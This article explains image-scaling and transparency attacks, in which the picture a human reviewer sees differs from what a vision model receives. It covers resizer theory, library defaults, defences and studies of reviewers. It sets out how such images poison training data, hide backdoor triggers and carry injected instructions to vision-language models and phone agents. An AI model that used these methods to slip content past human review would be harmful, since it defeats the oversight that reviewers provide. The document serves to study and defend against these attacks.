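# Images that look different to human reviewers and to models: evidence and defences

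## How one image file can show a reviewer and a model different pictures

An image-scaling attack alters a large image so that it turns into a different picture when software shrinks it to the size a machine-learning model accepts. Someone who opens the file at full size might see a sheep, while the model receives a wolf. The attack is possible because many image models take input of one fixed size, often only a few hundred pixels on a side, so software has to shrink most photographs first. People who look through training data for mislabelled pictures, review user uploads, or compare identity photos with faces assume that the picture on their screen is also the one the model receives.

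Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) first described the attack in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* and argued that developers trusted human review too much. Developers knew about data poisoning, the placing of harmful examples in training data to change what a model learns, but mostly did not worry about it because they believed that a person looking at the images would catch the bad ones. To show how this belief can fail, the researchers gave two pictures of sheep to a sample program that came with Caffe, then a popular framework for building neural networks. The pictures measured 224 by 672 pixels, and the program shrank them to the 224 by 224 that its model accepts. The model then labelled one sheep a white wolf and the other a lynx. These few examples show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would fool reviewers.

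The *reviewer view* is the picture a person sees when checking a file, usually at or near full size. The *model view* is the array of pixels the model receives after decoding, resizing and other preparation. The *resizer* is the software routine that shrinks the image. In an attack, the submitted file is the *altered image*, which looks like a harmless *cover image* in the reviewer view and becomes the *hidden image* in the model view.

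### From the file to the screen, and from the file to the model

A reviewer opens a portrait photograph, 3,000 pixels wide and 4,000 high, that someone took on a phone and uploaded. The web browser decodes the compressed file into a grid of colour values. Phones often store portrait shots sideways, with a tag that records which way to turn them, so the browser checks for this tag and turns the picture upright. It also scales the picture to fit the window. If parts of the image are transparent, the browser blends them with the colour behind the picture, usually white.

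The model's software starts from the same file as the reviewer's but can process it differently at nearly every step, including decoding. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that three widely used libraries (OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg) turn one image file into slightly different colour values, because some of them use a faster approximation of the arithmetic. The differences are too small to make the image look like a different picture, but models lose some accuracy when the decoder differs from the one used in training.

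Rotation does more damage. According to MDN's reference page *image-orientation CSS property*, browsers rotate pictures according to their orientation tag unless a page instructs them otherwise. PyTorch's manual page for *decode_image*, a common image-loading function, states that the function ignores the tag unless the programmer asks for it to be applied. In *Which Way Is Up?*, Shi and Gong (2026) measured how this affects five models that reconstruct 3D scenes from sets of photos, using pictures no attacker had altered. When they checked the official loading code in October 2026, it passed a correctly tagged portrait photo sideways to four of the five models. With three photos in a set of twelve turned sideways, the worst-affected model's score fell by 0.36 from 0.88, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the least-affected model's fell by 0.03. Applying the tag helps only when the tag is right,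 and in one standard collection the camera's own files label all 34 sideways photos as upright.

The next steps are resizing and cropping. PyTorch's *resnet50*, the documentation for a standard image classifier, describes shrinking the image to 256 pixels (232 for the newer version of the model), cutting out the central 224 by 224, and converting the pixel values. Shrinking the shorter side of the example photograph to 256 pixels gives an image of 256 by 341. The crop then removes a little over two fifths of that image, mostly at the top and bottom, so a photograph of twelve million pixels ends up with 50,176. A reviewer could plainly see a sign at the upper edge of the photograph, but it would be missing from the model view.

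The final number conversion is harmless because reversing it recovers the same picture. Software divides each colour value by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1, then subtracts a fixed average and divides by a fixed spread. Resizing is useful to an attacker because it cannot be reversed and discards the same pixels every time.

### Four pixels out of sixteen

Xiao and colleagues illustrated the weakness with the smallest case that works, a 4×4 image that becomes a 2×2 image. The simplest resizer, nearest-neighbour, fills each pixel of the small image by copying one pixel of the large one. Four output pixels therefore need four input pixels. In this grid the resizer copies the pixels marked C and never uses the others (which pixel it takes from each block of four depends on the software):

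```
C  .  C  .
.  .  .  .
C  .  C  .
.  .  .  .
```

If the four C pixels are black and the other twelve are white, a reviewer sees a white square with four black dots, but the model receives solid black. Changing the colours of those twelve doesn't affect what the model receives, so they can be chosen freely to show a reviewer something else.

At this size, the dots reveal the attack. They become much harder to spot as the original grows relative to the model's input, because the resizer copies a smaller share of the pixels. If the original is ten times as wide and ten times as high as the input, the resizer copies one pixel in every hundred. Other resizers blend neighbouring pixels, which constrains the attacker somewhat, since a weighted average now has to come out at the right value. The frameworks that Xiao and colleagues examined were still vulnerable. Most of them used bilinear resizing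 (a weighted average of nearby pixels) by default, and the sheep pictures were made for that method. The researchers also pointed out that large originals leave more room for the cover image, but a file with very odd dimensions may itself make a reviewer suspicious.

### Three ways for the two views to part

Resizing is only one reason a person's check can miss what a model later acts on. This section treats the pixel gap, the noticing gap and the timing gap separately, because a fix for one does little for the others.

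In the pixel gap, the person and the model receive different pixels. Image-scaling attacks belong here, and so does a trick with transparency. Formats such as PNG can store, besides red, green and blue, a fourth value for each pixel, the alpha channel, which records how opaque the pixel is. A viewer displays

displayed colour = α × stored colour + (1 − α) × background colour

where α runs from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (fully opaque). On a white page, a black pixel with α = 0.5 looks mid-grey. If the model's software throws α away, the model receives pure black.

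Around the start of 2024, Xia and Chen checked how 100 image-recognition systems, 80 open-source and 20 commercial, handled the alpha channel (*AlphaDog*, 2025). Ninety-eight discarded it, and the other two, both Google services, blended the picture with a solid white or black background. The researchers then made 6,500 altered images, which succeeded on every system that accepted the file format. In one, a person saw a street sign reading 20, but ChatGPT read it as 75. In another, a person saw Joe Biden, but Amazon's recognition service identified Barack Obama with 99.9% confidence.

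A 100% success rate is plausible because the attack doesn't require the model to make a mistake. The model correctly described the picture it received, which was different from the one the reviewer saw. A more capable model therefore offers no protection against this gap and might only describe the hidden image in more detail.

The transparency trick works only in grey areas, because each pixel has a single alpha value that scales red, green and blue together and cannot change the balance between them. That still covers X-rays, many documents and parts of road signs. The trick also depends on the background. Browsers mostly show white, but Windows 10 Photos and the Mac's Preview use greys, on which traces of the hidden image can appear. Xia and Chen showed altered images to 20 people recruited on a university campus, and all 20 saw the cover image and nothing odd. The group was small, so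 even if one person in seven would notice something, there would be about a one in twenty chance that nobody in the group did.

*Transparency Attacks* (2024) had already reported the same mismatch in object detectors, GPT-4's vision feature and the image generator Midjourney. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) exploited it in video, where players tend to use black backgrounds. Their attack succeeded in every test against five object detectors, a video-and-text model and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

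The obvious fix is to blend the file once onto a solid background and give that one flat picture to both reviewer and model. Blending only on the model's side is not enough. Xia and Chen report that images tailored to the two Google services also worked, which can happen only where the service's background differs from the one on the reviewer's screen. Their detector compares the picture without its alpha channel against the same file blended onto each of 256 shades of grey, and flags the file when the two sets of brightness values barely overlap. It flagged all 1,000 altered images and none of 1,000 ordinary PNG files from the web, but the test included no images made to evade it. Xia and Chen argue that the overlap needed to evade the detector would let the hidden image show through, and in their own example a 5% overlap does leave the outline of a dog visible behind a cat.

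Resizing an image for a model can also erase detail. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that differ at full size, such as one with three marks and one with two, but become bit-for-bit identical arrays when resized. They did this for three vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. On all 18 pairs that they scored, the model gave exactly the same output for both images. Further reasoning could not have helped, because the model received the same input for both. The pairs had to be constructed deliberately, and from 200 ordinary benchmark images the researchers got 48 pairs, only 8 of them with clearly legible marks. They did not measure how often everyday errors come from this kind of lost detail.

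In the noticing gap, the person and the model receive the same pixels, but the person misses something the model detects. The classic case is the adversarial example, an image with changes too slight for a person to see that alter the model's output. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) distinguishes adversarial examples, which perturb the model's input, from scaling attacks, which replace the picture when it is shrunk. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes a recent version in which the attacker starts from two images and tries to produce a file that looks identical to one but that the model describes as the other. The attacker needs full access to the part of the model that processes images, which is realistic for the many models whose makers publish them. Near-invisible text, such as pale letters on a pale background, is another example of the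 noticing gap.

Showing reviewers the image as the model receives it exposes a scaling attack because the hidden picture becomes visible, but they learn nothing new from that view of an adversarial example.

If someone replaces the picture at a web link after a reviewer approves it but before the training program downloads it, the program downloads a picture the reviewer never saw. Exploiting this timing gap requires no pixel manipulation.

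### What the attacker needs, and when resizing carries no risk

*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) sets out two goals for a scaling attack. The altered image must shrink to something close to the hidden image, and at full size it must be indistinguishable from the cover image. Without the second goal, an attacker could simply upload the hidden image. The attacker has to know which resizer the system uses and the size it shrinks to, but not the model, its training data or the features it relies on. A network that resisted every adversarial example would still be exposed, because the shrunken picture can be a clear image of something the reviewer never saw. The method can also hide a backdoor, a learned response that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, by making the trigger visible only after shrinking.

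Keeping the resizing settings secret is a weak defence, because Caffe, PyTorch and TensorFlow each offered only a few resizing methods when Quiring and colleagues compared them, and all three used bilinear by default. The attacker also has to get a file into the system with its pixels intact, and Xia and Chen list cropping, filtering and colour adjustment among the steps that can spoil a scaling attack. Their transparency attack requires much less knowledge, just that the system discards the alpha channel and roughly what background the reviewer's viewer uses.

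*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows how closely an altered image is tied to one size. The attacker in this study controls only the image. The researchers generated 300 textured scenes with a written instruction worked into each, and counted a success when a commercial model could not read the instruction at 512 by 512 pixels but could read it after the image was shrunk to 64 by 64. The success rate averaged 58.75% across four models. It fell to 17.68% when they shrank the same images to 128 pixels a side, and to 6.85% at 224. Part of that fall occurred because the images were made for the 64-pixel size, and an attacker who aimed at 224 from the start might do better. A model also judged whether the text was readable at 512 pixels, so the figures do not measure how many people would have spotted it.

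The scaling attack fails if the file already has the model's input size, because the system does not shrink it, as Xiao and colleagues noted in 2017. The erased-detail pairs of Cakiroglu and colleagues also disappear when a system passes images on at their native resolution. One defence is therefore to refuse every file of the wrong size. This suits an operator who controls the source of the images, though even then the images may need resizing. Xiao and colleagues found that Nvidia's sample self-driving models took input of 200 by 66 pixels, while the recommended camera produced frames of 1928 by 1208. A service that accepts public uploads cannot realistically require every image to be 224 by 224 pixels. A size check also does not address alpha channels or orientation tags, which a file of the right size may still carry.

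## Signal-processing theory: which pixels a resizer uses

Whether an attacker can exploit the shrinking step depends on how far the image shrinks and how many original pixels the resizer combines into each new one. Quiring and colleagues identified these two factors using signal processing, the branch of engineering that deals with measuring and transforming signals such as sounds and images.

### Shrinking as sampling

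A plot of brightness along one row of pixels is a wavy line, with slow waves where the picture shows sky and fast ones where it shows hair or small print. The frequency of a wave is the number of light-to-dark cycles it completes per pixel. The fastest wave a row can carry alternates between black and white pixels, completing one cycle every two pixels.

Shrinking the row means describing the same line with fewer measurements, or samples. The sampling theorem sets the limit. Samples can pin down a signal only if the sampling rate is at least twice the highest frequency in it:

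f_sampling ≥ 2 × f_highest

With fewer samples, several different waves pass through the same points, and nothing in the samples indicates which one the original contained.

Suppose a row of pixels alternates black and white, and the software keeps every second pixel, starting with a black one. The small image is then solid black. If it keeps every third pixel instead, the small image still alternates black and white, but each stripe now represents one three times as wide as the real ones. Both results are aliasing, which is false content caused by sampling too sparsely. Someone standing far enough from the original would see plain grey, because the eye blends fine stripes. Antialiasing produces the same grey by averaging neighbouring pixels before sampling.

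The more an image shrinks, the wider the area a resizer has to average over, because a smaller image can represent only slower waves. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) explain this rule in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, which is about scoring image generators consistently, a problem that involves no attacker. They mention the scaling attack as the worst case of ignoring the rule. When an image shrinks from 2,000 pixels a side to 299, the small version can hold at most about 149 cycles across its width. The resizer therefore has to remove any pattern that repeats more often than every 13 original pixels before sampling, or that pattern will show up as a different one.

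### The scaling ratio and the kernel width

The scaling ratio β is the original side length divided by the resized one. In the example of 2,000 and 299 it is about 6.7, so the resizer steps along the original in strides of 6.7 pixels and produces one new pixel per stride. At each stop it places a window over the original, multiplies every pixel in the window by a weight, and adds up the results. For a single row:

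d(p) = Σ w(pβ − u) × s(u), summed over the original pixels u

Here s(u) is the brightness of original pixel u, d(p) is the brightness of new pixel p, and w is the kernel, the function that sets each original pixel's weight from its distance to the centre of the window. Libraries differ slightly in where they put the centre. The kernel width σ is the number of original pixels along one side of the window.

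Nearest-neighbour resizing has a kernel width of 1, since it copies the closest pixel. The bilinear kernel is a triangle that falls from full weight at the centre to zero one pixel away on either side, so its width is 2. If the kernel is centred at position 3.3, pixel 3 gets a weight of 0.7 and pixel 4 gets 0.3. In two dimensions, each new pixel uses four original pixels, as Lohn (2020) also describes in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*. The bicubic kernel is a smooth curve four pixels wide, so each new pixel uses sixteen.

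All these kernels do some smoothing, but a triangle two pixels wide is far too narrow for a stride of 6.7. Along each row, it uses about two pixels and then skips four or five before the next window. In an example from Quiring and colleagues, a bilinear kernel shrinks a row of nine pixels to two, and only three of the nine affect the result.

### The share of pixels that count

The bound follows from counting. Each new pixel draws on at most σ_h × σ_v original pixels, where h and v stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. There is one new pixel for every β_h × β_v original ones. The share r of original pixels that the resizer uses therefore satisfies

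r ≤ (σ_h × σ_v) / (β_h × β_v)

A 2,000 by 2,000 image has four million pixels, and its 299 by 299 version has 89,401. With fixed kernel widths, the bound gives these shares:

| Resizer | Kernel width σ | Original pixels per new pixel | Share of the original used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 2.2% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 4 | 8.9% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 16 | at most 36% |
| Area | 6.7 (equal to β) | about 45 | 100% |

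For the fixed kernels, the share of pixels used falls with the square of the scaling ratio. If the original were 4,000 pixels a side, nearest-neighbour would use 0.6% of its pixels, bilinear 2.2% and bicubic at most 9%. Whoever supplies the file chooses its size, and so has some control over this share.

The real share of pixels used can be much smaller than the bound. The bilinear and bicubic kernels give zero weight to any pixel exactly one or two steps from the centre, so when the centre lands precisely on a pixel, only that pixel counts. In an example from the documentation for TensorFlow's *tf.image.resize*, five rows shrink to three, and the middle row of the result is an exact copy of the third original row. Quiring and colleagues found that at some whole-number ratios this happens at every kernel position, in both OpenCV and TensorFlow. At a ratio of 5, for instance, the bound is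 16% of the pixels for bilinear and 64% for bicubic, but both may use just 4%, the same as nearest-neighbour, in which case bicubic provides no smoothing.

Counting pixels also makes bicubic look better than it is, because its sixteen weights are very unequal. When the centre falls midway between pixels, a common version of the kernel gives each of the nearest four a weight of about 0.32. The other twelve have weights of 0.04 or less in absolute value, and some are negative.

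### Why so few pixels can carry a picture

As in the 4×4 example, whoever sets the few pixels with substantial weight determines the model view and can leave the rest of the cover image unchanged.

How visible the change is depends mostly on how much it shifts the local average, since a person at normal viewing distance blends neighbouring pixels much as antialiasing does. In the worked example, each new pixel stands for a block of about 45 original ones. Turning one pixel of a white block black is enough to change the nearest-neighbour result from white to black, and it lowers the block's average by about 6 of the 255 brightness levels. With bilinear resizing, four pixels would have to change, lowering the average by about 23 levels, which is easier to see but can still go unnoticed in a busy photograph. With area resizing, the new pixel is the block's average, so the model receives black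 only if the whole block also looks black to the reviewer.

The altered pixels form a regular grid whose spacing matches the resizer's stride. This grid is a high-frequency pattern chosen so that sparse sampling turns it into a coherent low-frequency one. Quiring and colleagues call this targeted aliasing, since the attack produces a chosen picture using the same effect that accidentally distorts a striped shirt in a photo.

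They showed how the scaling ratio and kernel width affect the attack by hiding a picture of a cat in another image. With a ratio of 4 and a kernel width of 1, the cat was invisible at full size. Widening the kernel to 2 made it visible, and at a width of 4 the attacker had to alter every pixel, so the attack failed. With a kernel width of 1 and a ratio of 1.3, the result was a mixture of both pictures. The cat stayed hidden when the resizer used about 6% of the pixels and showed when it used 25%. This test used only one pair of pictures, so the threshold may differ for others, and a detailed cover image should hide more than a plain one.

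According to BIFOLD, a Berlin machine-learning institute that publicised the research, similar attacks are possible on any signal, including video and audio, if software reduces its resolution without first smoothing it.

### Kernel widths in real libraries

The theory makes it possible to judge a resizer by reading its code. Quiring and colleagues did this in 2020 for the three libraries behind most machine-learning software at the time: OpenCV 4.1, the image functions of TensorFlow 1.14, and Pillow 6.0. They found these kernel widths:

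| Method | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

Lanczos is a wider, rippling kernel that keeps edges sharp. A method with a plain number in the table starts skipping pixels as soon as the scaling ratio exceeds that number, while a method with a multiple of β has a window that grows with the ratio. In the worked example, Pillow's bilinear kernel is about 13 pixels wide and uses every pixel, while OpenCV's and TensorFlow's are 2 pixels wide and ignore 91% of them. "Bilinear" in a configuration file can mean either kind of resizer.

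Parmar and colleagues found the same split independently. When they shrank a drawing of a circle eightfold, Pillow produced a smooth ring, while the default settings of OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch left jagged fragments much like those from nearest-neighbour. Fixed-width kernels damage ordinary images too. When the team shrank 300 photographs of faces and enlarged them again, PyTorch's fixed-width kernel recovered the originals less accurately than Pillow's, and at a ratio of 64 it did little better than nearest-neighbour. Lohn attributes Pillow's resistance to shrinking images in several steps, but Quiring and colleagues read the source code and found a window that widens as the shrinking ratio grows.

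The defaults have improved since then, though not everywhere. PyTorch's *Resize* lists antialiasing as on by default for bilinear and bicubic resizing since version 0.17 of its image package. Before that, the same code smoothed images in Pillow's format but not those already converted to PyTorch's own. The setting has no effect on nearest-neighbour resizing. In 2026, OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations* still lists bilinear as the default, although the developers recommend area resizing for making images smaller. Antialiasing is off by default in the function listing for TensorFlow 2.0 and in *op_image_resize* from Keras 3, a popular toolkit for building neural networks. In the last three libraries, a programmer who accepts the defaults may still get a resizer that skips most of the pixels in a large image.

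### What an ideal resizer would do

Quiring and colleagues derive two requirements from this analysis. Every original pixel should count, and all the pixels in a window should count equally.

The windows sit β pixels apart, so they leave gaps unless their width σ is at least β. A resizer can meet this condition for images of any size only by adjusting the window width to the resizing ratio. Wider windows that overlap help further, because each original pixel then contributes to several new ones (about four with Pillow's bilinear kernel), so a change meant for one new pixel also alters its neighbours.

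Coverage is not enough if most of the weight sits in the middle of the window, because pixels near the edge then hardly matter. A short calculation shows how much equal weights help. Let a window hold N pixels whose weights w₁ to w_N add up to 1, and suppose someone wants to shift the result by D brightness levels. The smallest total of squared pixel changes that achieves this is

D² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

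If one pixel in the window has all the weight, an attacker needs a total squared change of at least D² to shift the output pixel by D. If all N pixels have equal weight, 1/N each, the minimum is N × D², which is the most that any choice of weights can force for a window of that size. With 45 equally weighted pixels, the attacker has to make 45 times as much squared change as with one, spread over the whole window.

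Lohn compares TensorFlow's resizing with and without antialiasing, using an image shrunk from 100 by 100 pixels to 5 by 5. Without antialiasing, a new pixel depends on four original pixels, each with a quarter of the weight. With antialiasing, it depends on a wide patch of original pixels, none of which contributes more than a tiny fraction.

Area resizing meets both requirements, and in the laboratory Quiring and colleagues could not defeat it without making the hidden image visible at full size. Parmar and colleagues nevertheless recommend a bicubic kernel that widens with the ratio, because a plain average is a fairly crude filter. In theory, the perfect smoothing kernel extends infinitely far and removes every wave that is too fast while keeping all the others. A plain average lets some of the fast waves through. For example, stripes that complete one and a half cycles per block keep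 about a fifth of their contrast and reappear as false, wider stripes. The two recommendations have different aims, resistance to manipulation and fidelity to the original, but the two methods differ far less from each other than either does from a kernel that skips nine pixels in ten.

Averaging all the source pixels makes the resized image somewhat less sharp. In 2020, Lohn tested the effect on two standard classifiers with 1,000 unaltered photographs. Turning antialiasing on lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 85.0% for Inception V3 and from 71.3% to 69.0% for VGG16. Lohn attributes the loss to blur, which is plausible, but part of it could come from giving the classifiers images prepared differently from their training images. If so, training with the smoother resizer would recover that part.

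Area resizing is also slower, because it reads all four million pixels in the worked example, while nearest-neighbour reads only 89,401. Lohn reports that antialiased resizing can be orders of magnitude slower on large images. Quiring and colleagues also found area resizing clearly slower than nearest-neighbour, but they consider the extra time unimportant compared with the time needed to run a large neural network, though possibly prohibitive in real-time systems. The time saved by nearest-neighbour matters most on a phone or camera running a small model.

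### Pictures that survive averaging

The theory describes one shrinking step at a time. If a service first shrinks an image with a fixed-width kernel and then applies area resizing to the smaller copy, the hidden image can appear in the first step. Smoothing cannot remove it after that, because it is now an ordinary picture. An operator therefore has to check every step that shrinks an image.

A more basic limit is that the bound covers only hidden content carried by sparse pixels, not pictures whose coarse structure shows one thing and whose fine detail shows another. Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, made such pictures by combining the blurred shapes of one photograph with the fine edges of another. One looks like a tiger from nearby and a cheetah from a few metres away.

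People tend to notice only one of the two pictures in a hybrid image. Oliva and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which viewers saw hybrid scenes briefly. After 30 milliseconds they named the coarse picture, and after 150 milliseconds they named the fine one first. They did not realise there was a second picture. A reviewer looks for much longer, but usually from close up, where the fine picture dominates.

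Averaging does not help here, because it removes fine detail and keeps coarse shapes, which brings out the second picture. Area resizing uses every pixel and still produces the cheetah. Whether the tiger also remains depends on the size of the model view. In the brief-viewing experiments, the coarse picture contained waves of up to about 8 cycles across the image, and the fine picture began at about 24. Each cycle needs two pixels, so the fine picture disappears completely only when the model view is 48 pixels wide or less. At 299 pixels, the model also receives the tiger's edges.

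The scale-dependent text that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2026 fits this account, since its success rate was 67% with area resizing and smoothing and 68% with no defence. Reviewers can spot this kind of image without special tools by stepping back from the screen or viewing the file at the size the model receives.

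## Experiments with people: how often reviewers notice

Signal-processing theory predicts how many pixels an attacker has to change, but not whether a person will notice. At least two research groups have tested this with image-scaling attacks. Quiring and colleagues asked people what they could see in altered images. A group at Texas A&M University gave people a failing model to debug and recorded whether anyone suspected tampering.

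### Naming what the picture shows

Quiring and colleagues recruited 36 men and women from different professions in 2020. Each participant received three altered images for each of five ranges of scaling ratio, from 2–3 up to 7.5–10. The cover and hidden images came from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and the altered images were scaled down to 224 by 224 pixels. For each altered image, participants chose from the cover image's class, the hidden image's class and an unrelated one, for instance cat, dog and teapot. They could pick more than one. The researchers counted the attack as successful only if the participant picked the cover image's class alone.

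When the ratio exceeded 5, participants missed the hidden picture in most of the altered images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow. They always spotted it in the images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic resizers, whose windows widen with the ratio. Most of the images made for Pillow still turned into the hidden picture when shrunk, so a wide window doesn't always stop the attack, and the protection depends on someone looking at the images.

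Three images per range is a small sample, and an easy or difficult pair of pictures could shift the result. Quiring and colleagues therefore also compared altered images with their covers by calculation, using 120 pairs per range. Their measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared difference between the two images)

They treated a score above 25 as a strong match, meaning a typical difference of less than about 14 of the 255 brightness levels. They considered the attack a failure if the score was below 15, a typical difference of more than about 45 levels. For OpenCV and TensorFlow, the score rose with the ratio and passed 25, the same trend as in people's answers.

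A ratio of 5 is not unusual. Shrinking a phone photograph from 3,000 pixels wide to 224 gives a ratio above 13. If the model takes images 1,000 pixels wide, the ratio is only 3, and hiding a picture is harder.

The task differed from real review in two ways that push the result in opposite directions. Participants saw the name of the hidden class, a hint that no one checking uploads would have. But they had to recognise the hidden picture, whereas a reviewer only has to notice that something is wrong. This second difference mattered when the researchers tested images designed to get past a defence that repairs the pixels a resizer uses. Participants identified the attack in the vast majority of cases. In a few they named only the cover class, and on inspection those pictures were so distorted that particular classes were hard to recognise. The scoring rule counts such a picture as a success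 for the attacker, although a reviewer would probably have rejected it immediately.

Quiring and colleagues describe showing participants only altered images, so their study gives no false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean images that people wrongly call altered.

### Debugging a classifier that keeps failing

Kelly and Flanery (2024), in *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, tested whether people would think of an attack without being prompted. They received 129 survey responses, 78 of them usable. Respondents imagined that they were developing a model to tell cats from dogs and that it was performing badly. The survey did not mention that some of the training pictures had been altered.

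*Social Engineering meets Image Scaling Attacks* (Kelly, Flannery and Chamon Garcia, 2023), a poster with interim results, describes the scenario in more detail. Respondents had to be over 18 and at least vaguely familiar with machine learning. They received the information a real developer would have, including a description of the model and the data, the accuracy of their own model and a coworker's results on a similar project. The accuracy figures came from models the researchers had trained on clean and on altered images.

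In the interim results, most respondents correctly blamed the training images, but usually for the wrong reason. Some suspected a biased sample, and others thought some of the dogs had cat-like features. In the final results, two of the 78 respondents named tampering and five others remarked on suspicious noise, 9% in total. The true rate of noticing could be somewhat higher, because people who saw cat-like dogs may have been reacting to traces of a hidden image. Even apart from this, a sample of 78 is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 4% to 17%.

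The poster and the paper reach opposite conclusions from nearly the same numbers. Kelly and colleagues calculated in 2023 that about 11% of 65 qualifying respondents had noticed something. They considered this rate too high for the attack to work in a workplace, especially one with large teams, and rated the threat relatively low. A year later, Kelly and Flanery judged the detection rate low enough for the attack to be viable at work or in a university.

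Which interpretation is right depends on what the reviewers are protecting. If each member of a team had a 9% chance of noticing and they judged independently, ten people would have about a 61% chance that at least one of them noticed. For a training set, one discovery may be enough, because it gives the team a reason to inspect how the software shrinks every image. In an identity check, usually only one or two people look at each photo, and a single miss lets the impostor through.

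### What a flag is worth among ten thousand images

After the debugging exercise, Kelly and Flanery explained the attack and showed respondents seven images, three of them altered. On average, respondents marked 57.29% of the altered images and wrongly marked 37.11% of the clean ones. This is somewhat better than chance, but a flag from such a reviewer multiplies the odds that an image is altered by only about 1.5 (57.29 divided by 37.11).

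Suppose a reviewer with these rates checks 10,000 images, of which 100 are altered:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 57 | 43 | 100 |
| Clean | 3,674 | 6,226 | 9,900 |
| Total | 3,731 | 6,269 | 10,000 |

Only 57 of the 3,731 flags are correct, a precision of about 1.5%. Picking images at random would give 1%. If the team deleted every image the reviewer flagged, it would lose 37% of its data and reduce the share of altered images only from 1% to about 0.7%.

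Adding a second reviewer doesn't help much. If two such reviewers judged independently and the team acted only on images both had flagged, those would include about 33 altered images and about 1,360 clean ones. Precision would rise to about 2.4%, but the team would miss two thirds of the altered images.

False alarms outnumber correct flags because clean images are so much more common. For half the flags to be right, the reviewer could wrongly flag only 57 of the 9,900 clean images, or about one in 170. Automatic detectors have the same problem, although they at least apply the same threshold to every image.

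These figures apply only roughly to real review. Many of the respondents were students rather than professional image reviewers. Each rate is also based on very few pictures, so one clean photo with an odd texture could have raised the false-alarm rate considerably. The altered images in the quiz had exaggerated artefacts, which should have made them easier to spot than a careful attacker's images. The respondents also knew that an attack had taken place, and three of the seven images were altered. A reviewer who expects one altered image in a hundred would probably flag fewer images, both altered and clean.

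The published numbers are also inconsistent. Seventy-eight people judging three altered images each would make 234 judgements, and no whole number out of 234 comes to 57.29%. The two quiz rates match 64 or 128 people, and the percentages for education level match 127, not 78. Also, 48.72% of respondents said they had considered an attack, but only two had named one when asked what was wrong with the model. Hindsight might explain that gap, since the attack is easy to recognise as a possibility once someone has described it.

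The main conclusion holds even if the false-alarm rate is a large overestimate. If reviewers wrongly flagged a tenth as many clean images (3.7%) and still caught 57% of the altered ones, precision would be about 13%, meaning roughly seven in eight flags would still be wrong.

### Studies of other hidden content in 2025 and 2026

The most relevant human experiments from 2025 and 2026 hid content by means other than resizing. Research on content that depends on image size has continued, but without human reviewers, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests of scale-dependent text.

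The largest of these experiments tested whether people notice faint text on phone screens. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Differently*, studied AI agents that operate phone apps by reading screenshots. An attacker who controls an app can add misleading text in a colour that differs from the background by only 12 of 255 levels. The researchers showed a screenshot with such text to 186 people, and 88.7% reported nothing abnormal. The others mentioned things like a missing back button or an unusual layout, but nobody noticed the text. Another nine people used the app on their own devices, and all of them completed their task without noticing the text.

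None of the 195 people noticed the text unprompted, so the true rate of spontaneous noticing in this setting is probably below about 1.5%. Of the 186 people told where to look, 37.1% still could not see the text, and about 21.5% could see it only after turning up the brightness or zooming in. Even at six times magnification, 35.5% reported seeing nothing. Faint text is part of the noticing gap, so these rates do not apply to a hidden image that appears only after shrinking. The study suggests that people busy with another task rarely question how a picture looks, much like the respondents who were debugging a classifier.

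People also struggle to spot noise when they know to look for it. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes a test with 50 images, half of which carried noise designed to mislead vision-language models. When the noise could change each colour value by up to 16 of 255 levels, participants identified 42% of the altered images. With a limit of 8 levels, they identified 27.4% and were also less accurate on the clean images.

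A second test in the same paper ranks four attack methods by how conspicuous their changes are, but its percentages aren't detection rates. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each method, and had to select the 20 that looked most altered. The researchers told them that exactly half the images were altered, when in fact all of them were. Participants selected 84% of the images from the most conspicuous method and about 30% of those from each of the two least conspicuous ones. Because everyone had to select half the images, the average had to be 50%, whatever people could see.

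*When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025) found the opposite for image posts with harmful words worked into the picture. Four people who had been told to search for such words checked 300 posts each. They found about 96% to 98% of the words, depending on the type of camouflage. In a separate test with only six posts, participants who knew nothing about the camouflage still recognised most of the harmful ones. The words were large enough for a person to read, and the camouflage was a problem mainly for models. Warning reviewers therefore works well when the evidence is visible at the size they are viewing, whereas an image-scaling attack aims to leave only a thin scatter of changed pixels at that size.

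A better test of reviewers could borrow from *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for checking whether heavily modified images pass as real photographs. Participants rate 106 images in random order on a five-point scale from "Definitely Modified" to "Definitely Real", and can mark an image as unsure. Anyone who fails more than one attention check loses a large part of the payment. The task takes about eleven and a half minutes, or 6.5 seconds per image. At that pace, one person would need about 18 hours to look through 10,000 images.

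Testing people at a realistic rate of altered images would be expensive. If one image in a hundred were altered, a participant who reviewed a hundred images would see about one, so researchers would need hundreds of participants to measure how often people notice. A cheaper test with half the images altered would measure how well people can tell altered images from clean ones, but not how alert they stay when almost every image is clean.

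### The reviewer's software resizes too

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the picture people saw. In ordinary work, the picture depends on the reviewer's software, which often shrinks the image to fit a window or a page of thumbnails.

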